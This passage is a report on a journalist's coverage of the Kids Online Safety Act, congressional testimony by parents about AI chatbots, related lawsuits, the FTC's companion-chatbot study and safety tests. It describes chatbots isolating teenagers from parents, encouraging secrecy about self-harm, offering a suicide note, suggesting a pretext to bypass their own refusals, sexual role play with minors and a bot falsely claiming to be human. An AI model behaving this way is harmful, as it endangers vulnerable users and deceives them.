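# Lauren Feiner's coverage of AI chatbots, child safety and congressional hearings

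## Lauren Feiner and the Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 to early 2025

Lauren Feiner is a reporter in Washington, D.C., who covers technology policy, especially Congress's attempts to make the internet safer for children. She joined CNBC in 2018 as a general technology reporter and was covering policy there when The Verge, a technology news site, hired her in January 2024, according to Roush's *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter* (2024). In her five years at CNBC, she covered the Google search antitrust trial, industry lobbying and several attempts at new privacy laws. She was still The Verge's senior policy reporter in June 2026, according to her author page on the site, *Lauren Feiner*.

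Some of Feiner's recent stories are about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and about parents who blame chatbots for harm to their children. Many of the arguments in those stories first came up in the debate over an older social media bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote it to make online platforms protect minors from a list of harms. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

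### How the bill moved

A bill in Congress normally goes first to a committee, which may hold a hearing to question witnesses. The committee then holds a markup, a session where it amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber for debate and a vote. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members usually have to agree to end debate, a step called cloture, before a final vote. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that is unfinished at the end has to start again.

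In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents about the company's effects on young users. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal led five subcommittee hearings on children's safety online, then introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on February 16, 2022. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2022), from Blackburn's office, and the first bill text, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022), both carry that date. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously that July, The Washington Times (2022) reported, but the full Senate did not take it up. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2023, and the committee again approved it unanimously, according to a timeline by Tech Policy Press.

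The Senate voted 86–1 to close debate on July 25, 2024, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log for that day. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery's log for July 30 records the 91–3 vote on a package that combined KOSA with an update to a 1998 children's privacy law. An unsigned summary page at The Verge wrongly puts the bill's introduction in 2023 and the Senate vote in "late 2024", but Feiner's own articles have both dates right.

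### What the duty of care required

The fight was mostly about the section creating a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce specified harms to minors. The text the U.S. Senate passed, the *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), would have required companies to use "reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature". The harms included anxiety, depression, eating disorders, suicidal behavior, addiction-like use, bullying, sexual exploitation and the marketing of drugs. Design features meant anything that increases minors' activity on a platform, such as infinite scrolling, notifications or personalized recommendations. The bill applied to social networks, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 were likely to use. A chatbot that generates its own replies does not obviously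 fit any of those categories.

The same text would not have required platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content, or from reaching information on preventing or reducing the listed harms. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could have enforced the duty of care. State attorneys general could have sued over other sections, such as the required privacy settings and parental tools.

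Supporters treated the bill as ordinary product safety. In Feiner's *Senate passes the Kids Online Safety Act* (July 2024), Blumenthal calls KOSA "a product design bill". His full speech, in the Congressional Record's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), compares it to rules requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars and warnings on toys with small parts. He responded to concerns about censorship by saying that the bill blocked nothing and let young people, instead of an algorithm, choose what they saw.

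Opponents worried more that cautious companies would remove lawful posts than about the bill's actual requirements. A platform cannot know in advance which posts a regulator will link to a teenager's anxiety. It loses almost nothing by removing a lawful post, but a federal case could be expensive, so it has a reason to filter broadly. In November 2022 more than 90 groups warned Senate leaders that this would happen, and said that material for LGBTQ teenagers would suffer because politicians were already attacking it. Blackburn had made that fear more plausible by speaking of "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture" and bringing up KOSA shortly afterwards. An aide later said that these were separate issues and that the bill would not target any community.

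In February 2024 the sponsors made a concession by removing state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care. In *Passing the Kids Online Safety Act just got more complicated*, Feiner traced the change to fears that Republican officials would use that power against LGBTQ material. The LGBTQ organizations GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and The Trevor Project then dropped their opposition but did not endorse the bill. By mid-February it had 62 cosponsors, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the digital rights groups Fight for the Future and Electronic Frontier Foundation stayed opposed.

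The bill text partly supports each side. Blumenthal was right that a teenager could still search for anything. But the bill lists personalized recommendations as a design feature, and a recommendation system's only function is to choose content. The search exemption covers a support group that a teenager looks up by name, but not a post from the same group that appears unasked in a feed. The sponsors' distinction between design and speech therefore doesn't hold for recommendations, which determine most of what people see on social media.

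The three senators who voted no gave different reasons. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, thought officials might use the law against encryption and anonymity tools. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether platforms would hide climate news because it makes young people anxious. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, objected that the bill took its definition of mental disorders from a psychiatric manual whose publisher, he said, supports gender transition for children. Feiner pointed out that Lee had named the wrong association.

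### Age verification and preemption

KOSA stated that it did not require age verification, which means checking a user's age by an identity document, a face scan or another method stronger than asking for a birth date. Critics expected it anyway, because platforms owed special safeguards to users they knew to be minors, and "knowledge" included what a reasonable person would have concluded from the circumstances. A company unsure of its users' ages might find it safer to check everyone. Blumenthal denied that the bill would lead to age verification, which he said invited exploitation. In *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), on successor bills with the same disclaimer, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service likewise expects that some operators might verify ages to be sure of complying.

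Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, mattered because many states had passed their own child safety laws. When 32 attorneys general urged Congress in late 2024 to pass KOSA, they also asked that the final text leave states free to enforce stricter rules, Feiner's colleague Adi Robertson reported at The Verge.

### The students

On the day of the cloture vote, more than 300 high school students were on Capitol Hill with a weeklong ACLU advocacy program, asking lawmakers to vote no. Feiner's *The teens lobbying against the Kids Online Safety Act* (August 2024) quotes five of them. Lux Matt, from Louisiana, belonged to a New Orleans group for trans and queer youth that relied on Instagram to publicize its events, and feared that others would no longer find the group. Violet Philhower, from California, had sent friends a post with ten ways to quit vaping,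 and worried that platforms would filter out anything that mentioned addiction. The bill exempted that kind of advice, so platforms would block it only if they filtered more than the bill required.

The views of five students who came with an opponent of the bill cannot show what teenagers in general thought. Feiner more or less concedes this by writing that the ACLU "helped shape the understanding of KOSA for these students", disclosing that Matt's parent once worked there, and including two young advocates on the other side. One of them, Ava Smithing, described how recommendation algorithms had pushed her toward eating disorder content. The story does show that young people were lobbying on both sides, which is easy to miss in a debate that mostly set parents against companies.

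### X's edits and the House

In a February 2024 NPR interview, transcribed in WAMC's *How tech companies would be affected by the Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), Feiner said that the House "could still be an uphill battle". The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version on September 18, but only after an amendment removed the mental health harms from the duty of care. According to the transcript in Miller's *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance* (2024), Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, submitted a letter against the weakened text from 97 parents who had lost children. In October, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, called the details of the bill "very problematic".

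The last attempt to pass the bill came, unusually, from a social network. On December 7, Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of Elon Musk's X, announced changes she had worked out with the sponsors. Feiner's *X helps update Kids Online Safety Act in final push for passage* (December 2024) describes two of them. One barred the government from enforcing the duty of care based on users' viewpoints. The other limited the duty's coverage of anxiety and depression to "objectively verifiable" conditions linked to compulsive use. In *Blackburn, Blumenthal Statement on New 'X' Negotiated KOSA Text* (2024), released by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the sponsors said the changes should end the "false narrative" about censorship.

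The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) answered that the first change missed the point because the duty fell on platforms, not users. It argued that the FTC could still penalize a platform for showing lawful speech to minors and say that its complaint was about the algorithm. That reply is strong, but EFF's main example, in which the FTC pursues Reddit over a forum on overcoming eating disorders, is weaker because the bill already exempted information on reducing the listed harms.

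Johnson was unmoved and spoke of working with the incoming Trump administration on "the right bill". House leaders left KOSA out of the year-end funding bill, and it died when that Congress ended. Supporters blamed Meta and Google, but their evidence was circumstantial. They pointed mainly to a data center that Meta was building in Johnson's home state. Lobbying disclosures do not show how much a company spends on a single bill.

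### "Last stand" and what interviews can show

*The Kids Online Safety Act's last stand* (December 2024) is Feiner's longest account of these events and best shows how she works. It opens with Maurine Molak, whom Feiner met at a cafe on Molak's 14th trip to Congress. Molak's son David died by suicide in 2016, at 16, after what she describes as compulsive use of games and social media, and bullying on Instagram. Feiner contrasts her with Julie Jones, the mother of a 20-year-old transgender son and a 16-year-old nonbinary child, who feared that the bill would cut such children off from friends online. Jones said of parents who had lost children, "I don't think they're wrong. But I don't think I'm wrong either." Pairing the two mothers keeps the story from becoming one of grieving parents against lobbyists.

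Feiner focuses on the two mothers, but she also quotes Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future and Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, on whether officials could use the law against trans content. Kim Schrier, a Democratic representative and former pediatrician, defends the bill. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, says that getting a vote "might take an act of God". Haugen also appears and expects little. For Meta and Google, Feiner includes only an old company statement about Haugen's documents and a quotation from NetChoice, a trade group that represents both.

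Interviews like these are good evidence of what people went through, what they believe and what they did about it, but they cannot show that Instagram caused a death or that KOSA would have prevented one. Feiner mostly attributes claims to the people she interviewed, with phrases like "she believes" and "according to Molak", though she states some details of David's life as fact with no source but his mother. She also writes that the research on social media and mental health "isn't clean-cut" and that a causal link is hard to draw.

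In the article, Molak hopes the bill would have made Instagram answer reports of bullying, and the Senate text did give the largest platforms ten days to respond. That rule was separate from the duty of care, the most disputed section, and would have survived without it. Another parent, Erin Popolo, lost a 17-year-old daughter after online bullying and calls the bill "life-saving". But the bill protected only people under 17, so whether it would have helped depends on the girl's age when she was bullied, which Feiner does not point out. Feiner also does not challenge NetChoice's warning that KOSA would give Democratic attorneys general "power to censor conservative speech", although she reported earlier in the article that attorneys general could no longer enforce the duty of care.

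Feiner also leaves out context when she quotes Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, asking at the September markup whether all political speech causes someone emotional distress. The quote is accurate, but Crenshaw had begun by promising to support the bill, reluctantly, and wanted to go further and ban social media for children under 16.

### Feiner's own voice

Her own judgments are short and tend to come right after a critic's argument. In July 2024 she wrote that the censorship concerns were "not coming out of left field", citing Blackburn's remark. In December she wrote "These aren't idle fears" and cited a leaked document in which Andrew Ferguson, Trump's choice to chair the FTC, promised to fight "the trans agenda". On NPR she said that who decides what harms children's mental health is "a legitimate question". All three comments treat the critics' worry as reasonable, and she doesn't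 endorse the sponsors' assurances in a comparable way. But she never predicts that platforms would have removed LGBTQ material, and Ferguson's promise is evidence only of what a regulator might want, not of what the bill would have allowed.

She was also the guest on *What's next for KOSA, the controversial 'child safety' bill*, an August 2024 episode of The Verge's interview podcast, Decoder. On the episode's page, the host, Nilay Patel, not Feiner, calls the duty of care "a speech regulation, through and through".

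When Feiner published *Whatever happened to the Kids Online Safety Act?* (2025), around Trump's hundredth day back in office, nobody had reintroduced the bill. Paul Gallant, an analyst at the investment firm Cowen, told her that it was the leading child safety proposal in Congress but still faced "long odds". Trump had also moved to fire the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Some lawmakers now doubted that the agency could enforce such a law, while civil liberties groups feared that it would enforce one too eagerly against speech Trump disliked. Senators reintroduced KOSA that May with its duty of care intact, but the House later removed that provision.

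## Parents' testimony and lawsuits against chatbot companies

By September 2025, some parents were making much the same complaint to Congress about AI chatbots that Maurine Molak and other KOSA campaigners had made about social media. Three of these parents testified on September 16 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, whose chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had called the hearing. The official record is the committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

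Matthew Raine, from California, spoke about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. A mother from Texas appeared as Jane Doe. Her teenage son had also used Character.AI and was in residential psychiatric treatment. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had tested chatbots, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

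No company testified. Hawley said he had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone, and had invited other, unnamed companies. They declined, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*, published by Tech Policy Press. Marsha Blackburn, one of KOSA's two sponsors, twice read her office phone number aloud in case Zuckerberg wanted to call. All seven senators present sympathized with the parents, and nobody at the hearing challenged their sworn testimony.

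### What the parents asked for

Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification of AI products before children could use them, and a right to sue in open court. Garcia asked for age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, and for a law forcing companies to publish their own research. Raine's one demand was that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, either guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He called parental controls the "very, very minimum", because he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either. In written answers that October, published in *Questions for the Record* (Booker and Raine), he added that Congress should make Altman testify, require safety testing and impose penalties.

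The senators talked mostly about lawsuits. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, promoted a bill that would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm from their systems. Hawley said companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury". Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's other sponsor, said Congress could add chatbots to KOSA or deal with them separately. He treated the issue as one of product safety, as he had with KOSA, and compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes.

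### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam's parents thought he used ChatGPT for homework. They found the conversations on his phone about a week after he died in April 2025. *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025) quotes several of them. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it had "seen it all". When he wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT discouraged him from letting them find out. In another reply, it told him that he did not owe his parents his survival, and it then offered to write a suicide note. Raine says it also gave Adam practical help on his last night.

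ChatGPT sometimes showed Adam a crisis hotline, but the conversation continued. In his October answers, Raine said that when ChatGPT resisted a dangerous question, it also suggested a pretext under which it would answer. Adam used the pretext and got the answer. If Raine's description of the logs is accurate, ChatGPT detected the danger and still failed to act on it, which is worse than missing an ambiguous message.

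The family also counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam. This count is less informative than the quotations because it does not separate encouragement from attempts to help, such as warnings or hotline messages, and because chatbots usually write much more than their users do.

The Raines sued OpenAI. Citing public reporting, Matthew Raine told the senators that the company had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat a Google product to market. He said that OpenAI acknowledged flaws in its systems on the day the family sued, promised improvements and asked for 120 days. He also quoted an interview in which Altman said of users who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide and then died, "We probably didn't save their lives."

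Many others have since sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits and private plaintiffs brought five more complaints. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits in the city's Superior Court. It is unclear whether the Raines' case is one of them. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the question in that court is whether the law can hold the developer responsible at all.

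### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google in the fall of 2024. The founders had left Google to start the company and went back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

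Garcia testified that characters on the app engaged her son, Sewell, in sexual role play, acted as romantic partners and falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was a machine and that he needed a person's help. On the night he died, Sewell asked his companion character what it would think if he could "come home right now", and it urged him to. Software looking for explicit mentions of suicide would probably miss that exchange because the wording is ambiguous on its own, but the failure Garcia describes came earlier, when he had talked about suicide explicitly.

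Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' messages. Garcia said the judge had rejected that argument "so far". Blumenthal mentioned another defense, that a chatbot is a service and so isn't covered by product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective designs. Both defenses raise the same issues as the dispute over KOSA's duty of care, but chatbot companies are in a weaker position than social networks because their own software writes the replies, whereas social networks mostly select posts that other people wrote.

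Garcia also said the company had refused to let her see her son's last messages, calling them confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not.

No jury will decide the case. Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, CNN's Clare Duffy reported in a story republished as Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). (Dupré dates the Garcia settlement to 2025.)

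### Jane Doe's son

Doe's son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. She testified that within months he had daily panic attacks, stopped eating and bathing, lost 20 pounds and began to hurt himself. The family had set screen time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media accounts. Their experience is relevant to KOSA, which relied partly on giving parents better tools.

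Hawley displayed some of the messages on posters. In one, a character described its own self-harm as a secret it was sharing out of love. Others blamed the boy's parents for his self-harm and advised him not to show them his injuries. Hawley said the chatbot also kept pushing sexual conversation after the boy resisted. Doe added that messages mocked the family's Christian faith and described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

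Doe sued the same defendants as Garcia in the fall of 2024. Character.AI answered that the case belonged in arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces a court, and that a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100. Doe said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration and made her son give a deposition while he was in psychiatric care, against the advice of his treatment team.

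In her opening statement, Doe described the $100 as a limit on what the company could owe. Hawley then asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", she said yes, and Blackburn later repeated that it was an offer. A liability cap that a company claims in court is not a settlement offer. It is unclear whether Doe's lawsuit was among the five that Character.AI agreed to settle.

### What a case report can establish

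The parents' testimony has a value similar to that of medical case reports, which are detailed accounts of single patients and are often the first sign that a drug has a dangerous side effect. One genuine chat log is enough to prove that a chatbot sent a certain reply to a child. It can also prove that a safeguard failed, as when a hotline message appears and the conversation continues.

A log cannot show how common such conversations are. These families came forward because something terrible had happened, and nobody at the hearing could say how many teenagers had similar conversations without harm, or found them helpful. Garcia told the senators that her son's was "not a rare or isolated case". She may be right, but confirming that would take surveys and product tests like those Torney described. Raine also cited an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with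 ChatGPT before killing themselves. Even if that estimate is accurate, it doesn't measure how many of those deaths ChatGPT caused.

A log also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Raine believes that Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently when he wanted his family to find out. This is the most persuasive causal claim in the testimony, because the reply discouraged a specific step that might have led to a rescue, but it is still a belief about something that did not happen. All three parents remembered their sons withdrawing from them, which could be an effect of the chatbot, an early sign of depression that made the chatbot more appealing, or both. Doe had somewhat better evidence on this point. She said that her son had never hurt himself before and that his first injuries dated from the same time as the message about self-harm. Prinstein, who strongly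 favored regulation, told the senators that research on chatbots' long-term effects was still badly needed.

A lawsuit can succeed without resolving all of this, since a civil jury generally decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the parties settle, the case ends before a jury makes that decision.

Feiner described these deaths carefully. In *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots' impact* (September 2025), she briefly describes two of them, crediting The New York Times for both. The article came out days before the hearing and is mainly about a Federal Trade Commission study. She writes that ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old in California advice that "appeared to assist him in his death". She also writes that a 14-year-old in Florida died "after engaging with" a Character.AI companion, which gives the order of events without claiming that the companion caused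 his death. She doesn't name the boys or mention their parents' lawsuits.

Claims about motive at the hearing were less careful. Hawley called the companies' conduct a deliberate strategy to hold children's attention, and showed a leaked Meta document that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. He then asked Garcia and Doe to confirm that this had happened to their sons, adding, "I realize this a different company, but it's the same policy." Garcia agreed. But the document is evidence only about Meta, and both boys had used Character.AI. The chat logs show what Character.AI's chatbots wrote, but the company's internal records would be needed to establish what it intended.

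Two days later, Hawley requested such records from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, with a deadline of October 17, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The requests covered all communications about the companies' chatbot policies.

### What the companies changed

On the morning of the hearing, Altman published a post titled "Teen Safety, Freedom, and Privacy", promising changes to ChatGPT for teenagers. Hawley held up the post and said such companies could not be trusted. OpenAI had introduced parental controls by early October, but Raine wrote that safety still looked like an afterthought, and cited a Washington Post columnist who had got around the controls within minutes.

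Before the hearing, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, told Feiner that the company had invested "a tremendous amount of resources" in safety. He pointed to a separate version for users under 18 and a feature that gives parents information. In late October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots and leave them only one-time stories and videos. No federal law required the change, which came close to what Garcia had asked Congress to mandate.

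A year later, on October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice on its blog. Chapter 11 lets a business keep running while it reorganizes or sells itself under a court's supervision. The company told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and emphasizes development costs.

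Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company and makes the plaintiffs wait alongside its other creditors. It usually does not protect other defendants, such as Google. Character.AI's bankruptcy also raised the question of who would get the users' conversations. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general told the judge that privacy and the protection of minors had to be addressed before the sale.

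On December 2 the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which plans to keep the app running. Disney will pay another $20 million, partly for a license to some of the technology. Adult users' chat histories will move to the new owner, but minors' accounts and data will not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

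## The FTC's inquiry, surveys and product tests

Chatbot companies hold much of the information missing from the families' chat logs, such as how many teenagers use AI companions and how long they spend on them. On September 11, 2025, five days before the parents testified, the FTC announced it was ordering seven companies to provide this information: Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI.

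### A study with no accusation

The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, explains the procedure. The agency usually picks five to ten companies. A company that finds the demands too broad can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel them, but if it ignores them, the agency can take it to federal court. Staff then review the answers and usually write a public report, often years later. For example, the FTC (2025) issued a staff report in January 2025 on its 6(b) study of partnerships between big cloud companies and AI developers.

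Feiner stresses that the chatbot inquiry was "part of a study, rather than an enforcement action", and notes at the end of her article that the FTC could still open an enforcement probe if it found reason to. Both points are right. DLA Piper writes that the agency doesn't use 6(b) answers for law enforcement but that a study can influence which cases it brings later. The FTC can use a study to decide where to look, but it has to open a separate investigation to build a case.

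Feiner's account includes some details that the FTC's press release leaves out. She reports that the companies had 45 days to respond and had to explain how they planned to maintain their user bases. Both requirements are in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025). The release gives the vote as 3–0, and Feiner adds that all three commissioners were Republicans.

She doesn't mention privacy, but the FTC also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. Character.AI's bankruptcy made that question urgent a year later.

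She also quotes the firmest lines from Commissioner Mark Meador, who called chatbots "products like any other" and said the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later inquiries found violations. In the full text, *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), he is more alarmed and less certain. He opens with Adam Raine's death, says that Raine's case "is not an outlier" and calls chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm a threat "of a wholly new order". But he puts "allegedly" before each claim about what ChatGPT did, and writes that it is "far from clear" whether and why AI models behave this way.

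The commission's formal reasons were just as tentative. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* says that "media reports suggest" some companies released companions without adequate checks. It cites no evidence of the agency's own, so the FTC was starting from roughly what the press had already reported.

### What the companies had to disclose

The press release lists eight broad topics: how the companies make money from engagement, process what users write, develop characters, monitor for harm, reduce it, inform users and parents, enforce their own rules and handle personal data. The order is much more specific, with 23 numbered items. It generally covers the period since January 2022, and a company official has to swear to the answers.

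Each company had to give monthly figures, by age group, for its users, their chat sessions and the revenue they brought in. For time spent, the FTC asked for the median and the 95th percentile, the level that only the heaviest 5% of users exceed. Including the 95th percentile was a good choice, because a typical user's habits reveal little about a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

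The companies also had to report how often their chatbots produced sexual content for minors and how they had decided what to allow. They had to list the safeguards and age checks they had considered and give reasons for any they rejected. The FTC also wanted complaints with identifying details removed, any research linking a product to harm, and documents about concerns that employees had raised. In her *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak, who had been urging the commission to do such a study, cited press reports suggesting that employees had warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users.

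The order defines an AI companion broadly, as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. This stops OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT is not a companion, but it also means the usage figures will include a lot of homework help.

The resolution names the elderly as a vulnerable group, but the order puts everyone aged 25 or older into one category. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (2026), Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, asked the FTC to examine older adults too. They described a man whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

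Company records could show things that no survey can, especially what a company knew and which fixes it rejected. They could also provide some evidence of cause and effect, because the order covers A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. If the company assigns the versions at random, the test can show whether a feature keeps teenagers talking longer.

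The records also have weaknesses. A company may not know its users' real ages, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 can be counted as an adult. It also can't report harms it never looked for or heard about. And the public may not learn much about any single company. Tabor (2025), the commission's secretary, promised recipients in a cover letter that the FTC would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and would give ten days' notice before disclosing submissions marked confidential. The FTC could therefore report that several companies had rejected a safeguard without naming them.

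### What has come of it

*US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy* (Hughes, 2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the first answers were arriving by November 10, 2025. The FTC's report was still "forthcoming" when Chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke to MLex on June 23, 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published report or of an enforcement case arising from the study.

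Ferguson told MLex that lawmakers needed empirical evidence because the debate revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). He had a point, but his own agency had been receiving such evidence for seven months and had not yet published it. Ferguson also said the study would inform the FTC's enforcement strategy and signaled that the agency would be cautious at first.

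The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI belong to a different inquiry, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, two weeks after saying that it was investigating the companies in a probe it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. OpenAI is involved in both inquiries, but Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the study of companion chatbots. No one has said publicly that the subpoenas resulted from that study.

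### The survey of teenagers

Senators had no figures from the FTC in September 2025, so their main numbers came from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney, who runs the group's AI programs, said that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and that more than half used them regularly. The group had surveyed 1,060 teenagers, a sample Torney described as nationally representative.

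With that many respondents, chance alone would typically move the 72% by only about three percentage points in either direction. The definition of using a companion is a bigger source of uncertainty. In testimony, Torney counted both dedicated companion apps and general chatbots like ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support. The 72% also includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers have an artificial friend.

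Torney also said that 7 in 10 teenagers used AI chatbots and that only 37% of their parents knew, citing a 2024 Common Sense report on generative AI at home and school. The share who had tried a companion in 2025 was about the same as the share who had used AI tools of any kind a year earlier. Companion use may have grown very quickly, or some respondents may have understood "companion" broadly. The 37% comes from the older report, so it doesn't show how many parents know about companions in particular.

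Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency. This figure is much smaller than the previous one, but the two don't conflict, because the age ranges differ and this question is narrower. The GAO's figure is closer to what worried the parents at the hearing, because a teenager who asks a chatbot for mental health advice is more likely to be in trouble than one who chats with a cartoon character.

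Neither number measures harm. A survey of use shows how many young people a dangerous product could reach, but not how often the product fails. When use is as high as 72%, even a rare failure is important.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

Common Sense Media also tested the products, working with a mental health lab at Stanford Medicine. Its testers opened accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sex. In August 2025, the group published its results on Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

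In one conversation, a tester using a 14-year-old's account described a month of liquid dieting and heavy daily exercise. Meta AI asked whether the user felt as if they were dying. It then gave the user a list of weight loss influencers on request, and agreed that the hunger had gone because the body was burning fat. Torney also testified that Meta AI had joined in planning a suicide with test accounts. Only about 1 in 5 conversations with messages that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm led to an appropriate crisis response. The Washington Post reviewed the testing and, according to Torney, independently confirmed many of the results.

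These tests are good evidence that the safeguards could fail badly, even in response to explicit messages. The 1-in-5 figure is harder to interpret. The testimony doesn't include the number of conversations behind it, and the testers chose messages to look for failures, so the rate real teenagers encounter may be better or worse. Torney said safeguards often work only when users state their intentions outright, and weaken as a conversation gets longer. If so, short tests with explicit messages would make a chatbot look safer than it is for a teenager who hints at suicide over several months.

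Torney overstates what some of the examples in the testimony show. In one, a tester showed signs of psychosis, and ChatGPT praised the user's "Council of Gods" as sacred, which is a serious failure. Torney also says that ChatGPT encouraged the user to distrust family members. But in the quoted exchange, ChatGPT asks whether the user has talked to their mother, and says that her not understanding doesn't mean she wants to take anything away. It does flatter the user as misunderstood, which is also bad.

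Torney also said that Meta AI "prioritizes continued engagement". The transcripts, like Character.AI's chat logs, cannot establish a motive, and they are equally consistent with a badly trained model that gives agreeable replies.

The tests also go out of date. Common Sense Media got harmful replies from Meta AI as late as September 12, 2025, four days before the hearing, even though, according to Torney, Meta had repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems. Those results can't show how chatbots behave in late 2026, so someone has to keep repeating the tests. Torney asked Congress to require safety testing and public reporting of failures.

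### Whether chatbots harm or help

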